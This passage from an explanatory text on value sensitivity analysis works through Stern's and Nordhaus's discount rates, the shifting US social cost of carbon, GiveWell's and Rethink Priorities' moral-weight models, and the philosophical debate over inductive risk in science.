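Next the adviser chooses which value settings to try. These should be ones that the law prescribes or that somebody with a stake in the decision would defend. An adviser can easily omit a defensible setting. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics never considered *agent-relative ethics*, the view that people may care more about those close to them than about strangers. They trace the view to David Hume and think that it probably matches public attitudes around the world. It would justify giving less weight to distant generations, so an analysis that tried only near-zero rates of pure time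 preference might leave out what most people believe.

The adviser then runs the analysis once for each setting of the values and puts the results in a table of conditional findings. Next, the adviser holds the values fixed and varies the factual assumptions across the range that the evidence allows. Comparing how much the results vary in the two tests helps the client decide whether to pay for another study or debate priorities.

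### Stern against Nordhaus

The dispute between Stern and William Nordhaus over how fast to cut emissions suits this test well because both men stated their parameters. *Debating Climate Economics*, a report on the dispute, confirms that Stern's preferred discount rate was 1.4 per cent. That rate combines a pure time preference (δ) of 0.1 per cent, growth of 1.3 per cent a year and an η of 1, where η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Nordhaus's model of the same period used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent if growth is 2 per cent.

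Suppose climate change will do $1 million of damage in 100 years. With continuous discounting, that damage is worth about $247,000 today at Stern's rate and $4,100 at Nordhaus's, 60 times less. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) concluded that Stern's case for drastic immediate action depended decisively on the near-zero rate of time discounting together with the choice of η.

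Part of the gap, however, comes from growth, which is a forecast rather than a value judgment. Commenting on Stern's review, the economist Dasgupta (2006) separated two ethical questions: how to weigh future generations' well-being against our own, and how to weigh one person's well-being against another's regardless of when they live. A client could side with Stern on the first and Nordhaus on the second, so the table covers all four combinations. Each entry is today's value of the $1 million of damage.

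| Value settings | Growth of 1.3% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| δ 0.1%, η 1 (Stern) | $247,000 | $122,000 |
| δ 1.5%, η 1 | $61,000 | $30,000 |
| δ 0.1%, η 2 | $67,000 | $17,000 |
| δ 1.5%, η 2 (Nordhaus) | $17,000 | $4,100 |

Raising Stern's growth rate to 2 per cent halves his figure, from $247,000 to $122,000. Replacing his values with Nordhaus's as well divides the result by 30. Most of the gap therefore comes from values, but the exact share depends on where the calculation starts, because the Ramsey rule multiplies η by growth. Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. Growth accounts for 0.7 points of that gap if η is 1 and 1.4 if η is 2, so values account for between two-thirds and five-sixths of it.

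The labels in the first column are simplified, because Stern's 0.1 per cent accounts only for the possibility of human extinction and Nordhaus wanted his settings to fit market returns.

### Switching values and dominance

The client needs to compare these present values with a cost to reach a decision. Suppose a measure costs $50,000 now and would prevent all of the damage. If growth is 2 per cent, the measure is worthwhile only under Stern's settings. If growth is 1.3 per cent, it is also worthwhile under both mixed settings, but still not under Nordhaus's. The choice between these two forecasts therefore changes the decision for a client who holds one of the mixed views, but not for one who accepts Stern's or Nordhaus's settings.

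A *switching value* is the value of a parameter at which the preferred option changes. The measure breaks even at a discount rate of almost exactly 3 per cent, so with an η of 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the switching value of δ is 1 per cent. This makes the client's task much easier, because they only have to decide whether pure time preference should be above or below 1 per cent. The economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed would not all have given the same answer.

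A switching value holds only while the other parameters stay fixed. If η were 2 and growth still 2 per cent, the measure would fail even with no pure time preference. Forecasts also have switching values. Someone who accepts Nordhaus's δ and η should pay for the measure if they expect growth below about 0.75 per cent.

Sometimes an option is best under every setting, which is what *dominance* means here. For example, a coastal town might compare a sea wall with a restored salt marsh. At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, the wall yields a net benefit of $40 million and the marsh $45 million. At 5.5 per cent, the wall loses $10 million and the marsh gains $5 million. The marsh beats the wall and doing nothing at both rates, so supporters of either Stern or Nordhaus could vote for it.

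The town should still check the rates in between. Present value follows a curve as the discount rate changes, so a scheme can be worth having at both ends of the range but not in the middle. For example, a scheme that saves $4 million now, costs $50 million in 50 years and saves $100 million in 100 years is worth having at 1.4 per cent and at 5.5 per cent, but loses about $2 million at 3 per cent. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because scores move in a straight line as the client shifts weight from one attribute to another, so an option that scores highest at both ends also scores highest in between.

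### How much of the spread comes from values

With dozens of inputs, nobody can compare the spreads by reading a table. The analyst can instead use *variance decomposition* to attribute a share of the total variation in the results to each input. This involves running the analysis many times with different combinations of input values and calculating the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean.

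Combining Stern's and Nordhaus's values with slow and fast growth forecasts gives four discount rates: 1.4, 2.1, 4.1 and 5.5 per cent, with a variance of 2.63. Averaging over the two forecasts gives 1.75 for Stern's values and 4.8 for Nordhaus's, which have a variance of 2.33. Values therefore account for 88 per cent of the total variance. The same calculation for growth gives 10 per cent, and the remainder comes from η being multiplied by growth.

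These percentages are less objective than they look, because they depend on which growth rates the analyst chose to test. If the analyst had kept the same values but tried growth of 0.5 and 3 per cent, both well within the range economists forecast, the share due to values would have dropped to 39 per cent and the share due to growth would have risen to 55 per cent.

The calculation also gives every setting equal weight. An analyst can replace the equal weights on the growth settings with probabilities. A value setting has no such probability, but its weight might represent the share of the public that holds it, and the report should then name the survey that measured that share.

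### Losses to rich and poor

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars regardless of who loses them. *Equity weighting* counts a loss for more if it falls on someone poorer. A common formula for the weight is:

weight = (reference income ÷ income of the person who loses)^η

Suppose a flood causes a $1,000 loss for a person who earns $40,000 a year and a $500 loss for a person who earns $4,000 a year. Without weights, the total is $1,500, and most of it is the richer person's loss. If η is 1 and the richer person's income is the reference, the poorer person's loss is multiplied by 10 and the total rises to $6,000. If η is 2, it is multiplied by 100 and the total is $51,000. If η is zero, the total is the same as without weights, so an agency that simply adds up dollars has also chosen a value for η.

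The choice of reference income can mislead readers who compare weighted damage with an unweighted bill. If the poorer person's income is the reference and η is 1, the weighted damage from the same flood is only $600, and a flood defence that costs the richer person $2,000 might look like a waste of money. Weighting the payment as well reduces it to $200, so the defence still passes, with the same ratio of benefit to cost as before.

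A high η gives less weight to damage in a richer future, but with equity weights it also gives more weight to damage suffered by poorer people alive at the same time. A model with one average person per period includes only the first effect, so a client who cares a great deal about inequality will appear to care little about climate change.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget took up the idea in 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version kept the draft's recommendations for using distributional weights.

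### The social cost of carbon

The *social cost of carbon* is the value in today's money of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. American agencies have used estimates of it since 2008 to judge proposed rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The agencies published the estimates at several discount rates, which amounted to a value sensitivity analysis in public.

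The interim estimates of 2021 showed how the figure varied with both the discount rate and the estimated damage. For a tonne emitted in 2020, it was $14 at a 5 per cent rate, $51 at 3 per cent and $76 at 2.5 per cent. A fourth figure, $152, kept the 3 per cent rate but used the 95th percentile of the models' damage estimates. Readers could see that unusually high climate damage might change the figure more than the choice among those rates.

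In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated the models and lowered the rates. Its new figures for a tonne emitted in 2020 were:

| Near-term discount rate | Social cost of carbon (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 |
| 2% | $190 |
| 1.5% | $340 |

A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne, and has no other effects, is worth having at a discount rate of 2 per cent but not at 2.5 per cent.

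The revised Circular A-4 made a similar change for regulation in general. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new default was 2 per cent for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1 per cent for much later ones. The 7 per cent rate had represented the return on capital. An article in the Review of Environmental Economics and Policy, *Circular A-4* (2025), explains that the new guidance replaced it with a "shadow price of capital". Under this approach, an agency adds to a rule's cost if the rule displaces private investment, then discounts everything at the ordinary rate. This was an improvement, because how much investment a rule displaces is an empirical question, and agencies no longer had to build the answer into the discount rate.

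President Trump's administration undid most of this in 2025. Executive Order 14154, which he signed on 20 January, disbanded the interagency group behind the federal estimates and withdrew its work. A second order revoked the 2023 circular and brought back the 2003 one. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, reports that EPA had removed its link to the guidance behind the 2 per cent rate. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of OMB's guidance for federal programmes.

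In May, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, and that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Any estimate that the law did require should follow the 2003 circular and leave out damage abroad, unless the law required agencies to include it.

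Clark, who was then the White House's acting head of regulation, gave uncertainty as his reason. The uncertainties he listed include the human contribution to climate change, world population growth and the choice of discount rate. Most of these are empirical, and research could reduce them. The discount rate, however, depends partly on values, and the sensible response to disagreement about those values is to publish the result at several rates, as the agencies had been doing. The restriction to domestic damage is also a value judgment, because it determines whose losses count. Clark at least presents it openly as a policy of putting Americans' interests first.

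He also argues that dollar figures for climate damage mislead the public when they are presented beside more concrete costs. He has a point, since a reader can easily mistake $190 for a measurement. But damage without a dollar figure is left out of a total in dollars, which has the same effect as counting it as zero.

EPA has since applied the argument to other pollution. *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* (Hirji, January 2026) reported that the agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, but still counted the cost to industry. An EPA spokesperson replied that the agency still considers those health effects. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, said the agency could express its uncertainty by giving a range, as it had before.

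Discount rates still shape the figures that agencies do publish. In September 2026 EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, and GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a report to Congress on 1 October, gives the agency's estimate of the savings as $160 billion at a 3 per cent rate. The government's running account of what deregulation saves has a higher one. Under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, which sets a rate of 7 per cent, an ongoing cost of $200 million that starts in 2027 enters the account as $163 million. States can make their own choices: the governor of Virginia's new energy plan includes language about the social cost of carbon, as Pope (2026) reports in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

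### How the test goes wrong

An analyst can make almost any conclusion look robust by choosing a narrow range of values. EPA's 2023 rates ran from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the 2003 circular has 3 and 7 per cent, so the two sets don't overlap. If preventing the $1 million of damage cost $70,000 instead of $50,000, the measure would pass at every rate in the first set and fail at both rates in the second. Each administration could then truthfully say that the result did not depend on which of its rates it used.

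Advisers can honestly test too narrow a range of values if they start from a favourite number and add a little on either side. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but thought that economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. That uncertainty is a reason to test a wide range. Advisers can also write down how they will choose the settings before they run the model, and then check that the table of results includes the view of each party to the dispute.

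If a report tests too many settings, a busy reader will probably look for the result in the middle. Ten value settings and ten forecasts, for example, produce a hundred results. EPA published three figures in 2023, but the summary line of Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025), a news report on Clark's memo, mentions only "$190 per ton".

Splitting the difference between Stern and Nordhaus isn't neutral either, because the answer depends on whether the client averages their discount rates or their results. The average rate, 3.45 per cent, makes the $1 million of damage worth about $32,000 today. The average of their two results is $125,000, about four times as much. A switching value and a few settings, each labelled with the people who hold it, would serve this client better than a hundred results.

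A long analysis also gives politicians more to choose from. When EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2026, Trump said this would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion of regulatory costs. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* points out that the repeal's costs exceed those savings in EPA's own analysis. The Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* reports that the agency ran four scenarios, each of which included more than just the savings Trump quoted.

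The hardest problem to spot is a value that interacts with the model's structure. C2ES's *Calculating Benefits of Climate Policy* (2009) lists the discount rate, equity weighting and the time horizon among the key assumptions of climate-economy models. The horizon is the year in which the model's calculation ends. *The Economics of Inaction on Climate Change* describes an early version of Nordhaus's DICE model with a horizon 340 years after the start. Suppose a model stops after 100 years but the damage continues at a steady level for ever. At a 5.5 per cent discount rate, the model misses only 0.4 per cent of the damage's present value, but at 1.4 per cent it misses a quarter. A client who enters Stern's rate into a model built for Nordhaus's will therefore get too low a figure, and the output will not show the error.

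Changing a value judgment can also change the facts in a model. In models that calculate how much people save, a lower δ makes people more patient, so they invest more and the economy grows faster. An adviser who meant to hold growth fixed has then changed it by accident. Nordhaus's δ and η raise a related difficulty because he wanted them to match market returns. With growth of 1.3 per cent, they give a discount rate of 4.1 per cent instead of 5.5. If market returns had stayed the same, he would have needed a different δ or η. The $17,000 in the last row of the Stern and Nordhaus table may therefore not represent anyone's view, including Nordhaus's.

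## Letting users set the moral weights in charity and priority models

EPA chose the three discount rates behind its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon, and readers who preferred a different rate had to rerun the models themselves. Some charity evaluators, by contrast, publish models that let readers enter their own values. The best known is GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective programmes in poor countries.

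### From outcomes to units of value

GiveWell has to compare programmes that do different kinds of good. Some hand out cash, while others prevent deaths from malaria or correct clubfoot, a deformity of the feet that some babies are born with. It therefore gives each outcome a *moral weight*, which is a number of units of value. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, for one year. In simplified form, the calculation is a weighted sum divided by the cost:

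value per dollar = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) ÷ cost

Each n is how much of an outcome the programme produces, such as deaths averted, and each w is that outcome's moral weight. GiveWell (2025) currently uses these weights:

| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
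| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged 1 to 4 | 127 |
| Averting the death of a child aged 5 to 9 | 134 |
| Averting the death of a 40-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

A programme that prevents the deaths of 100 one-year-olds produces 12,700 units. For disabilities, GiveWell also needs a measure of severity, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. It rates clubfoot in both feet at 0.237, so correcting 100 cases for 50 years produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

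GiveWell derived the 2.3 weight for disability from its weights for deaths. It divided the weight for a death at each age from 10 upwards by the years of life remaining, then averaged the results. A user who halves the weights for adult deaths should therefore reconsider the weight for disability too.

### Where the weights came from

In 2008, GiveWell tried to avoid setting moral weights, preferring to leave the major judgments to donors and look for the best programme under several definitions of value. Later it asked its staff for their own weights and, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), used the median. By early 2019 the median was 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. But the staff had limited insight into the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights shifted as employees came and went.

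GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the results from 1,820 respondents. Only 44 per cent could read and write, so interviewers explained small risks using pictures and familiar examples such as lotteries.

One set of questions concerned a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people who caught it over ten years. Respondents said how much they would pay, in instalments, for a medicine or vaccine that cut their own risk by 5 in 1,000. Among those who showed they understood small probabilities, the average was $393, adjusted for local prices. Dividing this by 0.005 gives about $79,000 per death averted, or roughly 105 times what the average respondent consumed in a year.

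In another exercise, respondents imagined choosing for their community between a programme that saved one more young child and a programme that gave $1,000 to more households. Saving a child was worth an estimated 91 of these payments, with a standard error of 44. The separate estimates for Kenya and Ghana were 15 and 201, and both were even less precise.

Much of this uncertainty came from the 38 per cent of respondents who never chose the cash, even when the interviewer offered 10,000 payments. No finite number can represent their refusal to trade. Some of them doubted that the cash would reach recipients or that recipients would use it well, so they were partly answering an empirical question about cash programmes.

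The two methods also gave different results for age. Respondents would pay about 1.2 times as much to protect a child under five as to protect themselves. When deciding for the community, they valued saving someone aged 19 to 40 only about a ninth as much as saving a child under five. The estimate for people over 40 was negative, which Redfern and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for younger people, not as a wish for older people to die.

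In 2025 IDinsight tried to improve the questions in new pilots in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that techniques such as giving people time to think did not make their preferences more consistent. About a quarter of respondents still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash payments, about the same share as in Kenya in 2019. The refusals therefore seem to be a persistent feature of how people answer, though the pilots could not establish whether people would refuse the same trade in real life.

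After the 2019 survey, GiveWell raised the weight for averting a death to 100 units for both children and adults. To vary this weight by age, it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors. The resulting age curve is based 60 per cent on donors' answers, 30 per cent on the years of life lost, and 10 per cent on one employee's weights. The years of life lost also serve as a proxy for the IDinsight survey.

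People in Ghana and Kenya therefore had much more influence on the trade-off between life and income than on the differences between ages. They valued children under five most, whereas GiveWell's weights peak between five and nine. GiveWell gave donors the largest share mainly because it found their curve the most plausible, which was itself a value judgment.

GiveWell acknowledges these weaknesses. It calls its approach unsatisfactory because the approach relies on a series of ad hoc projects, and in its podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, it claims no "comparative advantage in arriving at truth" on these questions.

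### The weight that changes the ranking

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year through a cash programme, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as one unit and preventing the death of a child aged one to four counts as 127, the cash programme produces about 15 units and the malaria programme produces 254.

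Let w be the weight for averting a child's death. The programmes tie when 2w = 15, so the switching value is 7.5. Cash is the better choice only for a donor who values averting a child's death less than doubling one person's consumption for seven and a half years. Even the staff's old weight of 48 is far above that. The estimate for cash leaves out its effects on health and on neighbours, but if these made it four times as valuable, the switching value would still be only 30.

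The choice between malaria and clubfoot is much closer. GiveWell estimates that $10,000 could correct clubfoot for eight children, which is worth 240 units. Clubfoot would come first if the weight for a young child's death fell from 127 to below 120. A small change in either cost estimate could also reverse the order, so a donor shouldn't put much trust in this ranking.

These sums count only one kind of benefit for each programme. In practice, programmes that save children's lives usually also improve children's development, which raises their later incomes. GiveWell gives the example of a life-saving programme that is 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and an income programme that is 6 times as cost-effective. If the weight on consumption doubles, so that a life is worth 50 doublings of consumption instead of 100, the income programme rises from 6 to 12 and the life-saving programme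 rises from 10 to about 12, so they tie. A donor who forgot the effect on children's incomes would expect the tie at 60 doublings.

GiveWell now uses the 50-to-1 ratio for some of its own grants. In September 2025 GiveWell (2025) announced that it would spend up to $10 million in the first year on programmes that raise incomes, and would judge them by giving income gains twice their standard weight. It wanted to reflect the views of donors, staff and recipients who care more about income. The limit was less than 3 per cent of the $397 million GiveWell directed to programmes in 2024, so it still uses the standard weights for almost all of the money.

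In May 2026 GiveWell reported that the main cash programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households, was still not cost-effective enough to meet even the lower bar. In late 2024 new evidence had led GiveWell to raise its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness to three or four times the earlier figure, a larger effect than that of the change in values, which doubled the weight on income.

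Donors can test their own weights on GiveWell's top charities with an online tool, or by changing the inputs in a copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. Ghenis thought the spreadsheets were hard to explore casually because each charity has its own workbook with dozens of sheets. Ghenis's *Interactive replication of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model* offers a web version for six charities, where users can edit any parameter and immediately see the new ranking.

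### Comparing people with animals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares causes that are much further apart. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (Rethink Priorities, 2023) covers global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. The model uses a Monte Carlo method, drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the result and repeating this many times. The user sees a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

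Rethink Priorities' model gave the most promising animal welfare projects a much higher expected value than the leading health projects, though the animal welfare estimates were somewhat more uncertain. Even for fairly simple projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

Rethink Priorities compares hens with people using *welfare ranges*, where a species' range is the difference between the best and worst states its members can experience, with the human range set at 1. Its 2023 median estimate for chickens was about a third. The researchers looked for evidence of traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as how it learns from pain, and combined the results under several theories.

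The resulting estimates mix fact and value. Biologists can observe whether hens have a particular trait, but the estimates also assume that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, which no experiment could confirm. If a user lowers the chicken's range from a third to a tenth, nobody can tell whether the user doubts that hens feel much or thinks that other things matter besides feeling. As with the injury ratings in Denver, the remedy is to split the number. Users could give one number for how intensely hens feel and another for how much those feelings count compared with a person's. The first might remain uncertain for a long time, but users would know which of the two they disagreed about.

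### Dividing a budget among moral theories

A donor may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool represents each theory, or *worldview*, as a group of delegates who decide how to divide a budget. A donor who is 60 per cent confident in a theory gives it 60 per cent of the seats. Each worldview has scores from 0 to 1 for how much weight it gives to different beneficiaries, present and future people, kinds of value, and risk. The tool combines these with scores for what each project achieves. Users can change all of these scores, add their own worldviews and projects, and choose the voting rule.

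The choice of rule can decide which charity ranks higher. Suppose a donor is 60 per cent confident that only people matter and 40 per cent confident that animals matter too. Both views give a health charity 10 points. The first gives an animal charity 0 points, and the second gives it 100.

- *My Favorite Theory* follows the view with the most support, so the health charity gets everything.
- *Moral Marketplace* lets each view spend its own share, so the health charity gets 60 per cent and the animal charity 40 per cent.
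- *Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness* averages the points. The health charity gets 10 and the animal charity gets 0.4 × 100, or 40, so the animal charity gets everything unless extra money does less and less good.

The last rule assumes that a point means the same in both theories. That is a strong assumption, because a theory that counts billions of animals can override a more popular one just because its numbers are larger.

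Rethink Priorities found similar differences when it filled a parliament with the moral views reported in a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a community that tries to do as much good as possible. The My Favorite Theory rule favoured projects against global catastrophes. Averaging the points favoured shrimp welfare and AI projects, ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and three other rules spread the money widely. The voting rule is therefore another value parameter, and it is at least as hard to choose as the moral weights.

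A later version applies the tool to GiveWell's weights. Rethink Priorities compared Heifer International, a charity that gives farm animals and training to poor families, with three programmes that GiveWell had evaluated. The table shows each programme's score under GiveWell's weights and three alternatives.

| Programme | GiveWell's weights | Income counts 10 times as much | Disability counts 5 times as much | Farmed animals count |
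|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiracleFeet (clubfoot) | 1,299 | 3,633 | 5,455 | 1,169 |
| Malaria prevention | 1,106 | 3,050 | 1,106 | 998 |
| Heifer International | 826 | 8,183 | 826 | 366 |
| Contraception | 454 | 1,086 | 1,590 | 419 |

Heifer International rises from third to first when income counts ten times as much. If the scores rise in a straight line, it takes the lead once income counts about 1.85 times as much, which is less than the doubling GiveWell now uses for its income grants. However, Heifer's score comes from an outside assessment published in 2012, and GiveWell has not evaluated the charity, so a donor should check that assessment before debating the weight.

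### Choices that stay fixed

A user can put a weight only on effects that the model includes. GiveWell's standard models cover consumption, illness and death, so a donor who cares about autonomy or farmed animals cannot give either a weight. A physician who commented on GiveWell's blog complained that the weights leave out the long grief of parents who lose a child. GiveWell replied that survey respondents may already have considered grief, but that nobody can tell exactly what they took into account. A user who adds a separate weight for grief might therefore count it twice.

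Evaluators also build their models differently. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, says GiveWell makes more explicit reductions for weak evidence but counts more secondary benefits, such as the extra income that follows from better health. In 2022 Coefficient Giving estimated that its framework made the same grants look 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. For comparison, GiveWell (2020) calculated that its new moral weights made three life-saving charities look 4 to 13 per cent better relative to cash.

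Critics have also objected to the way GiveWell values death. Happier Lives Institute's *The Elephant in the Bednet* discusses how the choice between life-saving and life-improving programmes depends on why death is bad. If death is bad because it takes away good years, a newborn loses the most. On another view, a newborn loses less because they have little psychological connection to their future self. Users can express either view by changing the weights for each age, but GiveWell's default blends several sources and follows neither.

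The institute prefers to compare programmes by their effect on life satisfaction. GiveWell tried this measure in 2023 and estimated that $1,000 spent on mosquito nets produced 70 life-satisfaction points, each lasting a year, compared with 17 for StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy. This is good evidence that GiveWell's ranking doesn't depend entirely on its usual units. It doesn't settle the dispute about death, because analysts still have to decide how many points a lost life would have contained.

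Attitudes to risk can't always be expressed as moral weights. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a 10 per cent chance of saving 110 and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves 11 lives on average, so it ranks higher whatever positive weight the donor gives to a life. A cautious donor who prefers the first needs a different formula. The parliament tool has risk settings for this, but GiveWell's weighted sum does not.

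The formula also has no good way to count the survey respondents who refused to trade lives for cash. If they put an infinite value on a life, a single one of them would make the average infinite, while the median would not reflect how strongly they felt. Rethink Priorities notes that such people can have much more influence under other voting rules, though it also sees reasons to doubt that their answers reflect consistent preferences.

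### The problem of defaults

A donor who gives to one of GiveWell's pooled funds accepts GiveWell's weights, whatever the donor entered in the online tool. The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, works the same way. According to Rethink Priorities, the fund pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. A companion tool, Donor Compass, runs a user's own moral and empirical assumptions through the same model and suggests a personal division of the money. But contributions to the fund itself follow Rethink Priorities' recommended split, according to *Cross-Cause Fund*, an update on the first round of grants.

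Defaults can also influence people who do use the tools. One reader argued that Rethink Priorities underrates how many users will keep its default values, particularly among the people it most wants to influence. Many users may have little basis for choosing other values. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising* acknowledges that some people won't know how much confidence to place in each worldview, and suggests a short quiz to help them.

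Another reader, commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement of the Cross-Cause Fund, worried that the team behind it leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The reader had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, which is weak evidence of bias. The concern is still reasonable, because researchers who have spent years on animal welfare may disagree with other people about what matters, and the welfare ranges make such differences hard to see.

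Rethink Priorities chose the default size of each project's benefits in the parliament tool partly so that the worldviews would rank the projects in intuitive ways. That suits a teaching tool whose 19 original projects are hypothetical, but it means a plausible ranking is no evidence that the inputs are right. When Rethink Priorities made the benefits of one project aimed at reducing existential threats ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favoured that project.

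Developers could reduce the influence of default weights by asking users for their own weights before showing the defaults. They could also show several labelled settings side by side. GiveWell's spreadsheet does this for a few parameters, listing "conventional" estimates next to its own. For the choice between malaria prevention and cash, a tool could first ask whether averting a child's death is worth more than 7.5 years of doubled consumption. Most users could answer that without choosing between a weight of 100 and one of 134.

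## Handling judgments that cannot be turned into a parameter

Donors can change GiveWell's weight for a child's life because it is one number in a spreadsheet. Other value judgments can't be put in a single cell because they are spread across thousands of small decisions or are part of the meaning of the words in a report. Of these, philosophers have argued longest about how much evidence is enough.

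### How much proof is enough

Richard Rudner's argument concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly demand much more confidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound.

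The same test result can therefore count as proof in one case and not in another. Let p be the chance that a batch is bad, and suppose that using a bad batch does k times as much harm as throwing away a good one. Using the batch is better on average if p × k is less than 1 − p, that is, if p is below 1 ÷ (k + 1). The table uses invented values of k for three products whose tests have each left a 1 per cent chance that the batch is bad.

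| Product | Cost of using a bad batch, relative to discarding a good one (k) | Highest acceptable chance of a bad batch | Verdict at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt buckles | 5 | 16.7% | Use it |
| Polio vaccine for pet monkeys | 50 | 2% | Use it |
| Polio vaccine for children | 10,000 | 0.01% | Discard it |

Scientists often avoid this calculation by using a customary threshold. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that lists 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent as the usual significance levels and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project physicists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

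Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, because no one can control judgments made "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Douglas revisits this debate of the 1950s and 1960s in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but may never stand in for evidence. A toxicologist who worries about children can ask for more proof that a chemical is safe, but can't count that worry as evidence that it is dangerous.

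### Reporting the probability instead

The two vaccines in the table come from Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the classic reply to Rudner. Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. The claim "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A scientist who accepts it may endanger children, and one who rejects it may make a vet throw away a useful batch. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. But if the scientist tells both the doctor and the vet that there is a 1 per cent chance of live virus, each can make the right decision.

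EFSA's panel partly followed this advice on BPA. It published the roughly even odds behind its extra factor of 2, so a reader who wants a wider margin can see how much risk the panel accepted.

Rudner had already answered the proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept those hypotheses either, which leaves it unclear what they may write in a report. He also acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. He admitted that such difficulties "may be fatal".

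Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for people who advise policymakers. One reason is that advisers have to report in a form the client can use. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of a drought is between 60 and 70 per cent, and the official scale, like the IPCC's, reserves "likely" for chances of at least 66 per cent. The adviser has to decide whether to call a drought "likely", and it makes sense to consider whether a false alarm or a missed drought would be worse.

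Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg, two philosophers of science, use climate models to take the objection further. A global model divides the atmosphere into large boxes, and its builders have to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a cloud. They have limited time and computing power, so they work hardest on the results they consider most important, and a model that reproduces average temperature well may do worse on rainfall. Scientists then estimate probabilities partly from how closely the models agree. If the builders had cared more about rain in the Sahel than about global temperature, they would have built different models and reported different probabilities. Nobody can rerun the analysis with those priorities, because many people made the choices over several decades and new models contain code from old ones.

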